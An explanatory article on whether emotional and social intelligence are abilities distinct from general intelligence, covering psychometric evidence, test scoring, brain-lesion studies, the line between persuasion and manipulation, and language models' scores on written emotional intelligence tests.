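# Emotional intelligence and social skill in AI: are they distinct abilities, and can a system exceed people at them?

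## What emotional intelligence, social skill and superhuman performance mean

Emotional intelligence is the ability to notice emotions, work out their causes and effects, and manage them in oneself and in other people. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed it as a form of intelligence in 1990. Social intelligence is an older idea, which Edward Thorndike introduced in 1920, and psychologists have argued ever since over whether it is anything more than general intelligence applied to people. The argument now matters in practice because people go to large language models for advice and comfort. These AI systems, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, outscore the average person on several written tests of emotional understanding.

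The first question is whether skill with people is a separate ability, which a system could have or lack regardless of its other abilities. The second is whether a system could become better at it than people are. This matters because a system could use the same skills to comfort people or to manipulate them. The answers to both questions depend on how we define terms that people use loosely.

### One exchange, four steps

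Suppose a colleague has just been passed over for promotion. Someone asks how she is, and she says "I'm fine."

Suppose a colleague who has been passed over for a post says she is fine. A good listener first perceives that she is not, because her voice is flat and she answers too quickly. The listener then has to understand what she feels. She had expected the post, and the winner joined two years after her, so she is probably disappointed and somewhat humiliated, and by Friday she may be resentful. Next the listener has to choose a response. Suggesting lunch tomorrow is likely to go down better than announcing in front of the team that there will be other chances. Last, the listener has to carry it out in the right tone and at the right moment, and change course if her face hardens. People can fail at any of these steps after managing the ones before it, as when someone knows the kind thing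 to say but says it in a crowded lift.

A written test can pose the first three steps as problems, but the fourth happens only in a live exchange. *Quantifying social performance* (Wild, Cutler and Bachorowski, 2023) quotes Thorndike's definition of social intelligence as the ability to "understand and behave wisely" with others, which covers all four steps without separating them. It is clearer to use "social intelligence" for understanding other people and judging how to act with them, and "social skill" for what someone achieves in real interaction.

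Social skill is much harder to measure than emotional intelligence. Wild and colleagues point out that conversations are rarely correct or incorrect, and that a person's best performance may differ a good deal from their usual one. They suggest using the depth of a single close friendship as a sign of someone's best performance, and acquaintances' ratings of their friendliness as a sign of their usual performance.

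### The four-branch model

*What is emotional intelligence?* (Mayer and Salovey, 1997) gives the most influential account of emotional intelligence as an ability, dividing it into four "branches". These differ from the four steps above because they mostly leave out carrying out a response and include a branch about using one's own emotions. The table sets each branch beside the colleague's case and a type of question from the MSCEIT 2, the current version of the main test, which is described in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025).

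| Branch | In the colleague's case | A type of test question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Noticing the flat voice | Name the emotion on a face in a short video |
| Using emotions to help thinking (now "connecting emotions") | Letting one's own unease prompt a second look at her answer | Given a person's mood, pick the task they would do well |
| Understanding emotions | Seeing that disappointment may turn to resentment | Work out how a feeling will change after an event |
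| Managing emotions | Deciding that a quiet lunch will help more than a pep talk | Read about people interacting and choose the response that brings about a stated emotional result |

Even the questions about managing emotions only require people to choose a response, not carry it out. *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) explicitly separates the ability from behaviour, which also depends on motives, self-control and social style. Warm, outgoing people do only slightly better on the tests. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, tested emotional intelligence correlates at 0.25 with agreeableness and at no more than 0.15 with extraversion.

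The branches are also best read as four kinds of problem, which don't necessarily require four separate abilities. Mayer and colleagues conceded in 2016 that people's answers to the questions about using emotions had not revealed a separate ability. In the 2025 data, from 3,000 American and Canadian adults, the estimated correlation between understanding and managing was 0.91, so people who are good at one are nearly always good at the other. Perceiving correlated less strongly with the rest, at 0.52 to 0.57.

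All this concerns ability emotional intelligence, which psychologists measure with problems that have right and wrong answers. A second tradition measures "trait" emotional intelligence by asking people about themselves. Pérez-González, Saklofske and Mavroveli (2020) describe it as covering people's emotional dispositions and how good they believe they are with emotions. The two measures are almost unrelated. Mayer and colleagues had their 3,000 test-takers rate 28 statements, such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions", and the ratings correlated with the test scores at −0.07. Hughes and Evans (2018), in *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place*, argue that trait emotional intelligence is a collection of personality traits and should not be called "intelligence". If people's descriptions of their own emotional skill are such a poor guide to their ability, an AI system's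 description of its own empathy deserves no more trust.

### Knowing and feeling

Part of reading the colleague is working out what she is thinking, perhaps that she believes nobody has noticed and wants to avoid pity. Psychologists call this ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend "theory of mind". Most of the specialists polled by Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* used "theory of mind" and "mentalizing" as strict synonyms. The panel recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability, but most research on AI has kept the older term, "theory of mind".

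Their advice on empathy is more useful here. They reserve the word for experiencing another person's emotional state while keeping it apart from one's own, and would replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing". By these definitions, someone who knows that the colleague is hurt is mentalizing, and empathizes only if they also feel a pang on her behalf.

*Two systems for empathy*, by Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, suggests that the knowing and feeling sides of empathy can each fail without the other. The study looked at patients with damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. Eleven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, had trouble with the knowing side, such as taking another's perspective. Eight with damage further to the side, in the inferior frontal gyrus, had trouble with the feeling side. But the groups were tiny, and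 the empathy scores came from a questionnaire in which patients described themselves, which is weak evidence. The feeling-side difference also showed up on a scale of personal distress, meaning discomfort in tense situations, which is different from sharing a friend's sadness. Zaki (2011) adds that the two systems normally work together, and that experiments built to isolate them exaggerate how separate they are.

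Willingness to empathise is separate from the ability to do it. Earlier studies had found that patients with ventromedial damage were poor at recognising emotions, and Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, tested whether such patients simply preferred not to try. Before seeing each photograph of a child refugee, participants chose either to focus on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients chose feelings 47% of the time, against 37% for healthy participants, a difference too small to mean much in groups of this size. The patients showed no sign of avoiding empathy, at least in a laboratory.

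Whether today's AI models feel anything is an open question, but we can assess their performance without answering it. A model that correctly judges whether the colleague is hurt is right, whatever happened inside it. Mayer and colleagues discuss a similar problem, judging whether a friend is sad from a downturned mouth, slowed movements, gloomy remarks and a recent loss. A system can combine those cues without sharing the sadness. We can likewise judge a model's effect on the colleague by whether she feels better by the evening.

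Some skills in the four-branch model presuppose feelings, such as identifying emotions in one's own body or staying open to unpleasant ones. The test's questions are instead about a hypothetical person's mood, so a model with no moods can answer them correctly. A correct answer is evidence that the model knows about moods, but not that it uses any.

### What "distinct" can mean

People who call emotional or social intelligence "distinct" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that scores vary independently, so that skill at logic puzzles is a poor predictor of how well someone reads a colleague. The second is that training can improve the ability, or injury remove it, without changing other abilities. The third is that it has effects other abilities do not have, so that it predicts, for instance, which of several equally intelligent people will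 do well in a complaints department.

Arm strength shows how these can occur separately. People with strong right arms mostly have strong left arms, so the two scores are correlated. But a fracture can weaken one arm and spare the other, and a fencer's results depend on the arm that holds the sword. An ability can also be unrelated to others and still matter little. The ability to wiggle one's ears presumably has nothing to do with intelligence, and it makes little difference to people's lives.

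Scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists summarise that tendency in a statistical dimension called the general factor of intelligence. Hughes and Evans report that ability emotional intelligence typically has a loading of about 0.80 on this factor, which is in effect a correlation. Nearly two-thirds of the variation in emotional intelligence (0.80 squared, or 0.64) is therefore shared with general intelligence, so the case for calling it distinct is weak if "distinct" means that the scores are independent. But Hughes and Evans also report that emotional intelligence improves predictions of job performance after researchers have allowed for general intelligence, most clearly in jobs that demand a lot of emotional effort.

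Studies of brain injuries give some support to the claim that emotional intelligence can be lost separately from general intelligence. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence* (Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles, 2026) reviews four studies of people with brain lesions. In one, American veterans with ventromedial damage were worse at understanding and managing emotions than uninjured veterans of similar general intelligence, while damage higher up and to the side affected perceiving and using emotions. Another found that the brain regions supporting emotional and general intelligence partly overlap. Three of the four studies drew on the same register of veterans, and their samples were all men, so the four provide less evidence than four independent studies would.

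Which claim matters depends on what one wants to know about AI. The claim about separate training bears on whether a developer could build a brilliant scientific assistant with poor social skills. The claim about scores bears on whether general benchmarks already reveal a model's social ability. The human figures may not apply here, because they describe how people differ from one another, and AI models could differ from one another in other ways. The claim about consequences bears on whether social skill brings dangers of its own.

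### How high is "superhuman"?

"Superhuman" means better than people at a stated task, so the claim is vague until someone specifies both the task and the people. The lowest standard is the average person, in practice usually the mean of several hundred volunteers. A higher standard is the expert, such as a therapist or a professional negotiator, and a higher one still is the best individual. Chess has a world champion to compare against, but nobody has ranked the world's people by how well they would handle a given social situation. The highest standard is performance that no person could reach with any amount of talent or practice.

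A system can meet this last standard on quantity alone. No human could talk to 100,000 disappointed employees at once. A system that did so would far exceed people in throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time, even if each conversation were mediocre.

The bars are far apart. The MSCEIT 2 has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. If scores follow the bell curve, about 2.3% of people reach 130. A model that scored 130 would be well above average, but about 23,000 people in a city of a million adults would match or beat it.

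Written tests are also poor at showing whether someone meets the upper bars. Mayer and colleagues found their test less precise for high scorers. Someone who scores 130 could have a true score anywhere from about 115, which roughly one person in six reaches, to about 145, which roughly one in 700 reaches.

The scoring can also impose a ceiling. The original MSCEIT used consensus scoring, which gives an answer credit according to how many people, in this case experts, chose it. An answer chosen by 81% of the experts was worth 0.81, so a test-taker who noticed something most of them had missed would lose marks. The MSCEIT 2 uses veridical scoring instead. Eight psychologists marked the answers against research findings, discussed their disagreements and discarded the questions they could not settle. This scoring key is better, but the discarded questions may well include some on which someone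 exceptionally good at reading people would have stood out.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving someone, bypassing their reasoning, or exploiting weaknesses in it. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which is the fair kind.

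Suppose the colleague is now thinking of leaving and her manager wants her to stay. He shows her the criteria for the next round of promotions and the parts of her record that meet them, all true and easy to check. This is persuasion, but he would be manipulating her if he falsely told her that the firm she is applying to is about to cut jobs.

Now suppose the manager truthfully tells her that her team will struggle without her, but chooses to say it on the evening when she feels most worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists making someone feel guilty, along with charm and exaggeration, among the tactics a person might try after giving reasons has failed. One can argue in the manager's defence that the team's trouble is a real consideration and that a decent person would feel guilty about it. But one can also object that he chose that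 evening because her judgement was at its weakest. A transcript would not show which view is right, because his words would be the same either way.

People with high emotional intelligence can still manipulate others. Mayer and colleagues list handling other people's feelings "to achieve a desired outcome" as one of the skills of managing emotions. They don't specify who must desire the outcome, so a con artist who reads his victims well has the full ability.

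The remaining difficulty is whether manipulation requires intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that manipulators intend to move someone's attitudes away from what the manipulators themselves regard as ideal. On that view, we would have to decide whether an AI system has intentions and ideals before we could accuse it of manipulation. A definition based on how the influence works avoids this problem, because researchers can check whether a system told the colleague something false, or used her low opinion of herself to influence her, without first establishing that it intended anything.

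## Studies of people: are these abilities separate from general intelligence?

Soon after Thorndike proposed that people have a separate social intelligence, David Wechsler, who created the best-known IQ tests, offered a simpler explanation. *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* (Meyer, Sommer and Hildebrandt, 2021) quotes him as believing that "social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations". If he was right, anyone good at abstract reasoning should also be good with people, given similar interest and practice, and a test of social intelligence would measure general intelligence through questions about people.

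Early research supported Wechsler's view that social intelligence is not separate from general intelligence. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) recounts how psychologists struggled to show that their tests of social intelligence measured anything IQ tests missed. In the 1960s Lee Cronbach, an authority on testing, wrote that "this line of approach is fruitless", and few people worked on the subject for some decades. Interest picked up in the 1980s with studies of how people communicate emotion without words. It picked up again with research on emotional intelligence, which also had to show that it was measuring something IQ tests missed.

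### How factor analysis works

Psychologists can check Wechsler's claim by giving many people many tests and seeing which scores are correlated. Suppose several thousand adults take four tests: doing arithmetic, rotating shapes in the head, naming the emotions on faces, and choosing how to calm someone down. This table shows invented correlations between their scores.

| | Arithmetic | Rotating shapes | Naming emotions | Calming someone |
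|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rotating shapes | | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Naming emotions | | | 1 | 0.52 |
| Calming someone | | | | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unseen dimensions, called factors, that would produce such a table. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If two tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings on that factor.

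If the tests shared only a single general factor, and each had a loading of 0.6 on it, every pair would correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the table, every pairing of a test about people with a test about things does correlate at 0.36. But arithmetic and rotating shapes correlate at 0.61, which is 0.25 more than predicted, and the two emotion tests correlate at 0.52, which is 0.16 more. Adding a "things" factor with loadings of 0.5 on arithmetic and shapes accounts for the first difference (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), and adding a "people" factor with loadings of 0.4 on the emotion tests accounts for the second (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

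Squaring the loadings for naming emotions shows that the general factor accounts for 36% of the differences between people and the people factor for 16%. The other 48% comes from luck and from features specific to that test. These invented figures would mostly support Wechsler, but the people factor's 16% would partly support Thorndike.

The same table also fits a description with no general factor, in which people have one ability for dealing with things and another for dealing with people, and the two abilities correlate at 0.64. This is much higher than the 0.36 correlation between any test of one ability and any test of the other, because a single test measures only part of an ability, and does so with error. Adding a general factor above the two abilities would explain why they correlate, but the description would fit the table equally well without it.

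Most intelligence researchers now use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has narrow skills at the bottom, ten to fifteen broad abilities in the middle (such as spatial or verbal ability) and general intelligence at the top. *Overemphasized "g"* (Stankov, 2017) recounts that two of the model's three namesakes disagreed about the top layer. John Carroll thought general intelligence belonged there, while John Horn preferred to stop at correlated broad abilities. The practical question is whether emotional and social intelligence belong in the middle layer as abilities of their own.

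### Allowing for unreliable tests

People misread questions, get tired and make lucky guesses, so their scores on two versions of the same test never agree perfectly. A test's reliability measures how closely the two sets of scores would agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the studies that Bryan and Mayer collected, reliability averaged 0.63 for tests of social intelligence and 0.74 for tests of emotional intelligence.

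This limits the correlations researchers can observe. Even if a typical social test and a typical emotional test measured exactly the same ability, their scores would correlate at only √(0.63 × 0.74), or 0.68. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by this limit, so an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.44.

The correction is fair on average but risky when a test is unreliable. The least reliable social test in the collection had a reliability of 0.10. If it were paired with a typical emotional test, the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.10 to 0.37, and any error in the observed figure would grow in the same proportion.

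### What 87 studies found

Bryan and Mayer pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies of about 24,600 people and corrected them all for unreliability. They sorted the tests into three groups. People-centred tests covered emotional intelligence, social intelligence and "personal intelligence", the ability to understand personality. Thing-centred tests covered numbers, space and abstract patterns. A mixed group covered vocabulary, reading and long-term memory, which concern both people and things.

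| Average correlation with | People-centred tests | Mixed tests | Thing-centred tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred tests | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mixed tests | | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Thing-centred tests | | | 0.74 |

If the tests had nothing in common except general intelligence, people-centred and thing-centred tests would correlate at about √(0.43 × 0.74), or 0.56. They actually correlate at 0.29. By the same reasoning as in the invented table, the abilities behind the two groups of tests correlate at roughly 0.29 ÷ 0.56, or 0.5. This estimate is rough because the three averages come from different sets of studies, but it is well below the 1.0 that Wechsler's remark implies.

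However, the people-centred tests correlate with one another much less strongly than the thing-centred ones do, mainly because of the social intelligence tests. These have an average correlation of only 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence, no higher than with tests about things. That average is based on 21 correlations from 468 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.37. Social intelligence tests also correlate less with one another (0.33) than with tests of verbal knowledge (0.38) or short-term memory (0.38).

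The old social intelligence tests support neither Wechsler's view nor Thorndike's. They correlate too weakly with other tests to be measuring general intelligence, and too weakly with each other to be measuring one social ability. Bryan and Mayer suggest that better tests might show that social intelligence is more closely related to the other people-centred abilities. That may be true, but the existing tests can't settle it.

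Tests of emotional intelligence correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.50 on average. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, scores on six such tests correlated at between 0.34 and 0.68, and a single factor described them acceptably. In the 87 studies, however, broad tests of emotional intelligence correlated with each other at 0.52, and tests of recognising emotions from faces, voices and bodies did so at 0.57, but the correlation between the two kinds was only 0.33. Someone who is good at recognising fear in faces may therefore be only slightly better than average at working out what would calm a frightened person down.

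There are other reasons for caution. John Mayer helped create the theory of emotional intelligence and its main test, and he had already proposed the division between people and things that the study set out to check. The participants in 58 of the studies were university students. Bryan and Mayer also concede that the mixed tests may fall in the middle simply because people need to read well to answer all the other tests.

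### Where emotional intelligence fits

A pooled average can't show where emotional intelligence sits among the other broad abilities, because that requires one group of people to take all the tests. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, gave 688 college students fifteen measures of five conventional abilities and six measures of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. The results fitted well with a hierarchy in which emotional intelligence is a broad ability in the middle layer, alongside conventional ones such as spatial ability. Its loading on general intelligence was 0.80. This is the source of the high figure mentioned earlier, and it makes emotional intelligence look much less separate than the 0.29 in Bryan and Mayer's table does.

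The two figures can be reconciled because they measure different things. The 0.29 is a typical correlation between two individual tests. The 0.80 is the correlation between an ability estimated from six measures and a general factor estimated from all twenty-one, which removes most of what is peculiar to any single test. If spatial ability also had a loading of 0.80, it would correlate with emotional intelligence at 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, which isn't far from the rough estimate of 0.5 above. Emotional intelligence therefore seems to be about as separate from spatial or mathematical ability as broad abilities usually are from one another, or perhaps slightly more so.

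*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated MacCann and colleagues' study on 830 people using different, non-commercial tests, and again found support for a hierarchy. The change of tests matters because MacCann and colleagues, like much of the field, had used the original MSCEIT, and a flaw in that one test could have produced their result.

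But MacCann and colleagues also found an adequate fit for a description with no general factor, only eight correlated abilities, three of them emotional. Researchers often judge fit by an index that runs up to 1, where anything above about 0.95 is excellent. The hierarchy scored 0.977 and the eight abilities scored 0.976, so, as with the invented table, we can't tell from the data which description is right.

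### The Geneva test

The Geneva Emotional Competence Test is more detailed because it scores four skills separately. For recognition, test-takers watch 42 short clips of actors speaking a nonsense sentence and pick one of 14 emotions for each. For understanding, they judge what someone would feel in each of 20 situations. For managing other people's emotions, they consider 20 workplace conflicts and choose between responses such as compromising, giving way and standing firm. For regulating their own emotions, they consider 28 upsetting events and choose two of four reactions to each, such as accepting what happened or blaming themselves.

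Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, gave this test and a short set of abstract puzzles to 821 American undergraduates. They fitted a bifactor model, in which every score depends directly on both a general factor and one specific skill, as in the first solution to the invented table. The general factor accounted for 40% of the variation that the model explained. The specific factor for regulating one's own emotions accounted for another 25%, and the remaining specific factors for 6% to 11% each.

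Recognition, understanding and managing others correlated with the puzzles at an average of 0.29, but regulation did not (−0.03). The general factor accounted for nearly two-thirds of the explained variation in understanding and none of it in regulation. Once the general factor was accounted for, recognition, understanding and managing others had so little reliable variation left that Simonet and colleagues advise against interpreting those scores separately. *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* (Völker, 2020) also found that regulation had the weakest links to other abilities, in a sample of 188 German students.

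The regulation scale is the part of the test most independent of intelligence, but it also looks least like an ability test, so it may not show that regulating emotions is a separate ability. Its questions ask people how they would react, which is close to asking them to describe themselves. Students who worried more tended to choose worse reactions, with a correlation of −0.30 between regulation and neuroticism. Simonet and colleagues accept that the scale may partly measure personality. They suggest asking people what they should do, rather than what they would do, to see whether the scores then correlate with intelligence.

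In the same study, Simonet and colleagues found that recognising emotions predicted students' grades, on average almost two years later, even after allowing for puzzle-solving and personality. But the puzzles measured only abstract reasoning, and Völker found that recognising emotions, understanding them and managing other people's emotions were related mainly to general knowledge and verbal skill. Students with larger vocabularies may therefore have done better on both the emotion test and their exams, without emotional skill itself improving their grades.

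A similar doubt applies to many findings of this type, including those about job performance. An IQ test is an imperfect measure of intelligence, so a second test that partly measures intelligence can improve a prediction without measuring anything new. Bryan and Mayer raise this problem, but they also mention that personal intelligence predicts results in courses about people and not in science and mathematics. This is harder to explain the same way, because a test that only captured general intelligence the IQ test had missed ought to help predict both.

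### The revised MSCEIT

Mayer and colleagues, who include the MSCEIT's creators and staff of its publisher, developed the 2025 version through five studies: a trial with 43 users, a scoring exercise with eight experts, a pilot with 523 people, the main study of 3,000, and a comparison of the old and new tests in 221 people. They started with 159 questions and kept 83, dropping those that were unclear, too easy or unfair to some groups.

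Before the main study, Mayer and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that a single factor would describe the results. The single-factor model scored about 0.87 on the fit index, below the minimum of 0.92 they had set. A model with four factors, one for each branch of the theory, scored 0.93. Three of the four factors correlate very highly, so the main split is between perceiving emotions and the other three branches, which matches the divide in the 87 studies. Mayer and colleagues consider whether perceiving emotions might be a broad ability of its own, but want evidence from other tests before deciding.

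None of the five studies included a test of general intelligence. They help show whether emotional intelligence is one ability or several, but the case that it is separate from general intelligence still depends on older tests.

A single score can mislead, because a person or an AI system could look ordinary on one version of the test and well above average on the other. Both versions have an average of 100, but the same people averaged 104 on the old one and 114 on the new one. Even after corrections, scores on the two correlated at only 0.69.

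### Who decides which answer is right

All these results depend on the answer key, which is much harder to write for emotions than for arithmetic. Mayer and his colleagues first argued for scoring answers by the consensus of the general public. They reasoned that emotional expressions evolved as signals, so most people should read them correctly. They later recommended using experts' answers instead.

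Consensus scoring penalises anyone who reads emotions better than most of the panel. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, give the example of a fake smile, which few people can spot. Suppose that 80% of a panel take a posed smile for happiness and 10% see that it is posed. Someone who is fooled then earns 0.80 points, while someone who sees that the smile is posed earns 0.10. Over ten such photographs, the better judge of faces would score 1 point and the worse judge 8. A panel of experts should at least raise the level of skill above which people are penalised.

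Scoring the original MSCEIT by experts' answers instead of the public's made little difference in practice. Fiori and colleagues found that the two scoring keys correlated between 0.94 and 0.99 for the parts of the test, compared with 0.26 on its predecessor. They suspect that the test's developers achieved this agreement by choosing questions on which experts and the public already thought alike, which would have removed the questions that could identify an exceptional person.

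Consensus scoring may also reward agreeableness. Stankov reports a correlation of 0.42 between consensus-based scores and this personality trait, although ability tests normally have almost no relation to personality. He leaves open whether the scoring method explains the correlation or whether emotional intelligence is partly a matter of personality.

The Geneva test scores its questions about understanding using a theory of how people's judgements of events lead to emotions, instead of counting votes. If something unexpected blocks a person's goal and someone else is responsible, the theory predicts anger, so "anger" is the correct answer even if most people choose "sadness". A test-taker can therefore score higher than everyone who has taken the test before. But wherever the theory is wrong, the answer key is wrong too, and Mayer and colleagues point out that psychological theories usually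 fit the evidence imperfectly.

One could also ask the person in the photograph or story what they felt and mark answers against that. Mayer and colleagues rejected this "target scoring" because it suits only some questions and some people react in unusual ways. They chose veridical scoring for the MSCEIT 2 and gave the eight experts manuals of 12 to 22 pages on the relevant research to guide their marking. This makes the scoring less likely to repeat popular errors, although the experts can still reward only insights that psychologists have already had.

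Some questions have no right answer until someone specifies a goal. Fiori and colleagues describe an employee who suppresses her anger when her boss criticises her. This is wise if she wants to stay on good terms with him, but less wise if she wants to keep her self-respect. The MSCEIT 2 deals with this by stating the emotional result the response should achieve.

The choice of scoring key matters a great deal for AI because language models learn from what huge numbers of people have written, so they ought to be good at giving the popular answer. A high score under consensus scoring could mean that a model understands emotions well or only that it knows what most people would say about them.

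### Why the tests are weak at the top

The original MSCEIT was also too easy to separate good performers from excellent ones. Fiori and colleagues analysed the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person on the same scale. A question is most informative about people who have roughly an even chance of getting it right, so a question that nearly everyone gets right is useful mainly for identifying those who struggle.

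Most of the MSCEIT's questions were easy. The test was most informative about people more than one standard deviation below the mean in ability, about a sixth of the population. It did little to distinguish levels of ability among average and above-average people. On 43 of the 50 questions about perceiving emotions, the most common answer was that the emotion was absent, so people could do well by repeatedly giving that answer. The MSCEIT 2 is more demanding, but it is still less precise for high scorers than for others.

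This weakness also affects the argument about separateness. Many of the studies gave the original MSCEIT to university students, who are probably above average on the whole. If the test doesn't distinguish good students from excellent ones, their scores will correlate weakly with everything, including IQ. Correcting for reliability should fix some of this, but perhaps not all, because a test's published reliability is an average over everyone who took it. Emotional intelligence may therefore be somewhat less separate from general intelligence than it appears in these studies.

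It also means that researchers know almost nothing about the people who would be the best standard for judging superhuman performance. At the top of the range, emotional intelligence and general intelligence could be closely correlated or completely unrelated, and these tests would hardly detect the difference.

### When one ability fails and another survives

Correlations show whether two abilities usually go together. Researchers test whether one can exist without the other by studying people in whom an injury or a developmental condition has impaired only one of them. For example, the veterans described earlier who had ventromedial damage handled emotional problems worse than uninjured veterans of similar general intelligence. Meyer and colleagues cite equally selective losses of the ability to recognise faces or voices, both after brain damage and in developmental disorders.

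Among healthy people, the ability to recognise faces shares only 3% to 31% of its variation with general cognitive ability, depending on the study. Whether skill with faces looks like a separate ability also depends on the task. In two samples of 151 and 209 people, accuracy on difficult face tasks was distinct from general ability, while speed on easy tasks reflected a single factor shared by faces and objects.

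Finding people who have lost social ability but still reason well is not enough to show that the two abilities are separate. If judging emotions is simply harder than answering IQ questions, mild damage to a resource they share might affect emotional judgment first. Researchers also need to find the opposite case, in which general reasoning is poor and social ability is intact. Psychologists often suggest Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, but it is better evidence about social motivation than about social intelligence. Most people who have it have an intellectual disability, and many are strikingly sociable, but people can be eager to talk to strangers without understanding them.

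Autism seems to show the reverse pattern. Difficulty with social communication is part of the diagnosis, and many autistic people have average or high IQs, so high general intelligence doesn't guarantee that someone will interact easily with people. This is weaker evidence about which ability is responsible, because a conversation can go badly from noise, anxiety or the other person's misunderstanding as well as from poor social reasoning.

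People with psychopathic traits can be charming and good at manipulating others while feeling little remorse or concern. They may understand people perfectly well but have no inclination to use that understanding kindly. Psychopathy is therefore evidence about the difference between understanding people and caring about them, which matters for the risk of manipulation, but not about whether social understanding is separate from general intelligence.

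These cases make it hard to argue that social ability is only general intelligence applied to people. They don't show that it develops independently, because an adult might need general intelligence to learn about people and then store what she learned in a form that can be damaged separately. They also don't show that evolution gave humans a special social faculty. Meyer and colleagues describe a rival view, the expertise hypothesis, on which faces are special only because nearly everyone gets so much practice with them. If so, bird experts should develop similarly specialised skills with birds. Another suggestion is that general intelligence is partly a by-product of social abilities, which would mean that Wechsler had the relationship backwards.

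### From people to machines

The correlations found in people don't predict what we will find in AI, because the correlation between two abilities depends on the population as well as the abilities. For example, taller children tend to know more words because they are older, but this correlation largely disappears among adults of the same age. Similarly, if bigger AI models are better at everything, their social and scientific scores will rise together even if separate processes inside the models produce them. But if developers train some models mainly for conversation and others mainly for programming, the correlation will be weaker. Researchers can only tell which is happening by comparing many models.

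The general factor may depend heavily on how human brains work. Stankov describes a theory in which it arises statistically because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, such as those that control attention, and not because a single "general intelligence" causes people to do well on all of them. Its size also depends on which tests researchers include. By his figures, it accounts for about 35% of the variation in typical batteries of reasoning tests, but about 24% when the battery also includes tests of hearing, touch and other senses. The processes a machine uses for different tests might overlap more or less than a person's, or in different places.

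Völker's results suggest that much of what emotional intelligence tests measure is acquired knowledge, closely tied to words. A language model learns about emotions from the same text that gives it its vocabulary, so a model with excellent general knowledge is unlikely to do badly on written questions about emotions. Perceiving emotions is the part of emotional intelligence most separate from general intelligence in people, and a machine can't learn it from text alone.

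The clinical cases show that someone can reason well and still have trouble with people, so a machine could in principle do the same. How likely this is depends on how the machine is trained. If the expertise hypothesis is right, practice alone is enough to make an ability separate, so developers' choices about what a model practises could separate its social skill from its general reasoning.

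## Written tests of emotion and mental states, taken by AI models

Language models do well on written questions about emotions, as their training on text would suggest. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The models answered 81% of questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

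| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Works out what someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Names the two emotions that someone feels together or in succession | 85% | 67% |
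| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks two reactions to an upsetting event at work | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks a way to deal with someone else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average, at 76%. Newer models have overtaken all six. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six would match the models' average on the test of naming pairs of emotions, and about one in twenty on the test of managing other people's emotions.

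### A question about a stolen idea

*Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a University of Geneva press release about the research, includes a sample question in which a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The test-taker chooses the most effective reaction for Michael from four options: argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent the colleague, or steal an idea back. The answer scored as correct is to talk to his superior.

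This is the only one of the four options likely to get Michael the credit without starting a fight. Arguing might relieve his anger, but it would put the colleague on the defensive. Resenting the colleague would change nothing, and stealing an idea back would also be theft. A test-taker can therefore find the answer by elimination, without knowing much about Michael's situation. A friend giving advice would want to know whether Michael can prove the idea was his, and might suggest a quiet word with the colleague first, which isn't one of the options.

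### Who the models beat

The human averages come from 112 to 200 students, university staff or online workers per test. Schlegel and colleagues didn't test therapists, mediators or anyone else who handles emotions for a living, so the results show only that the models outscored ordinary people.

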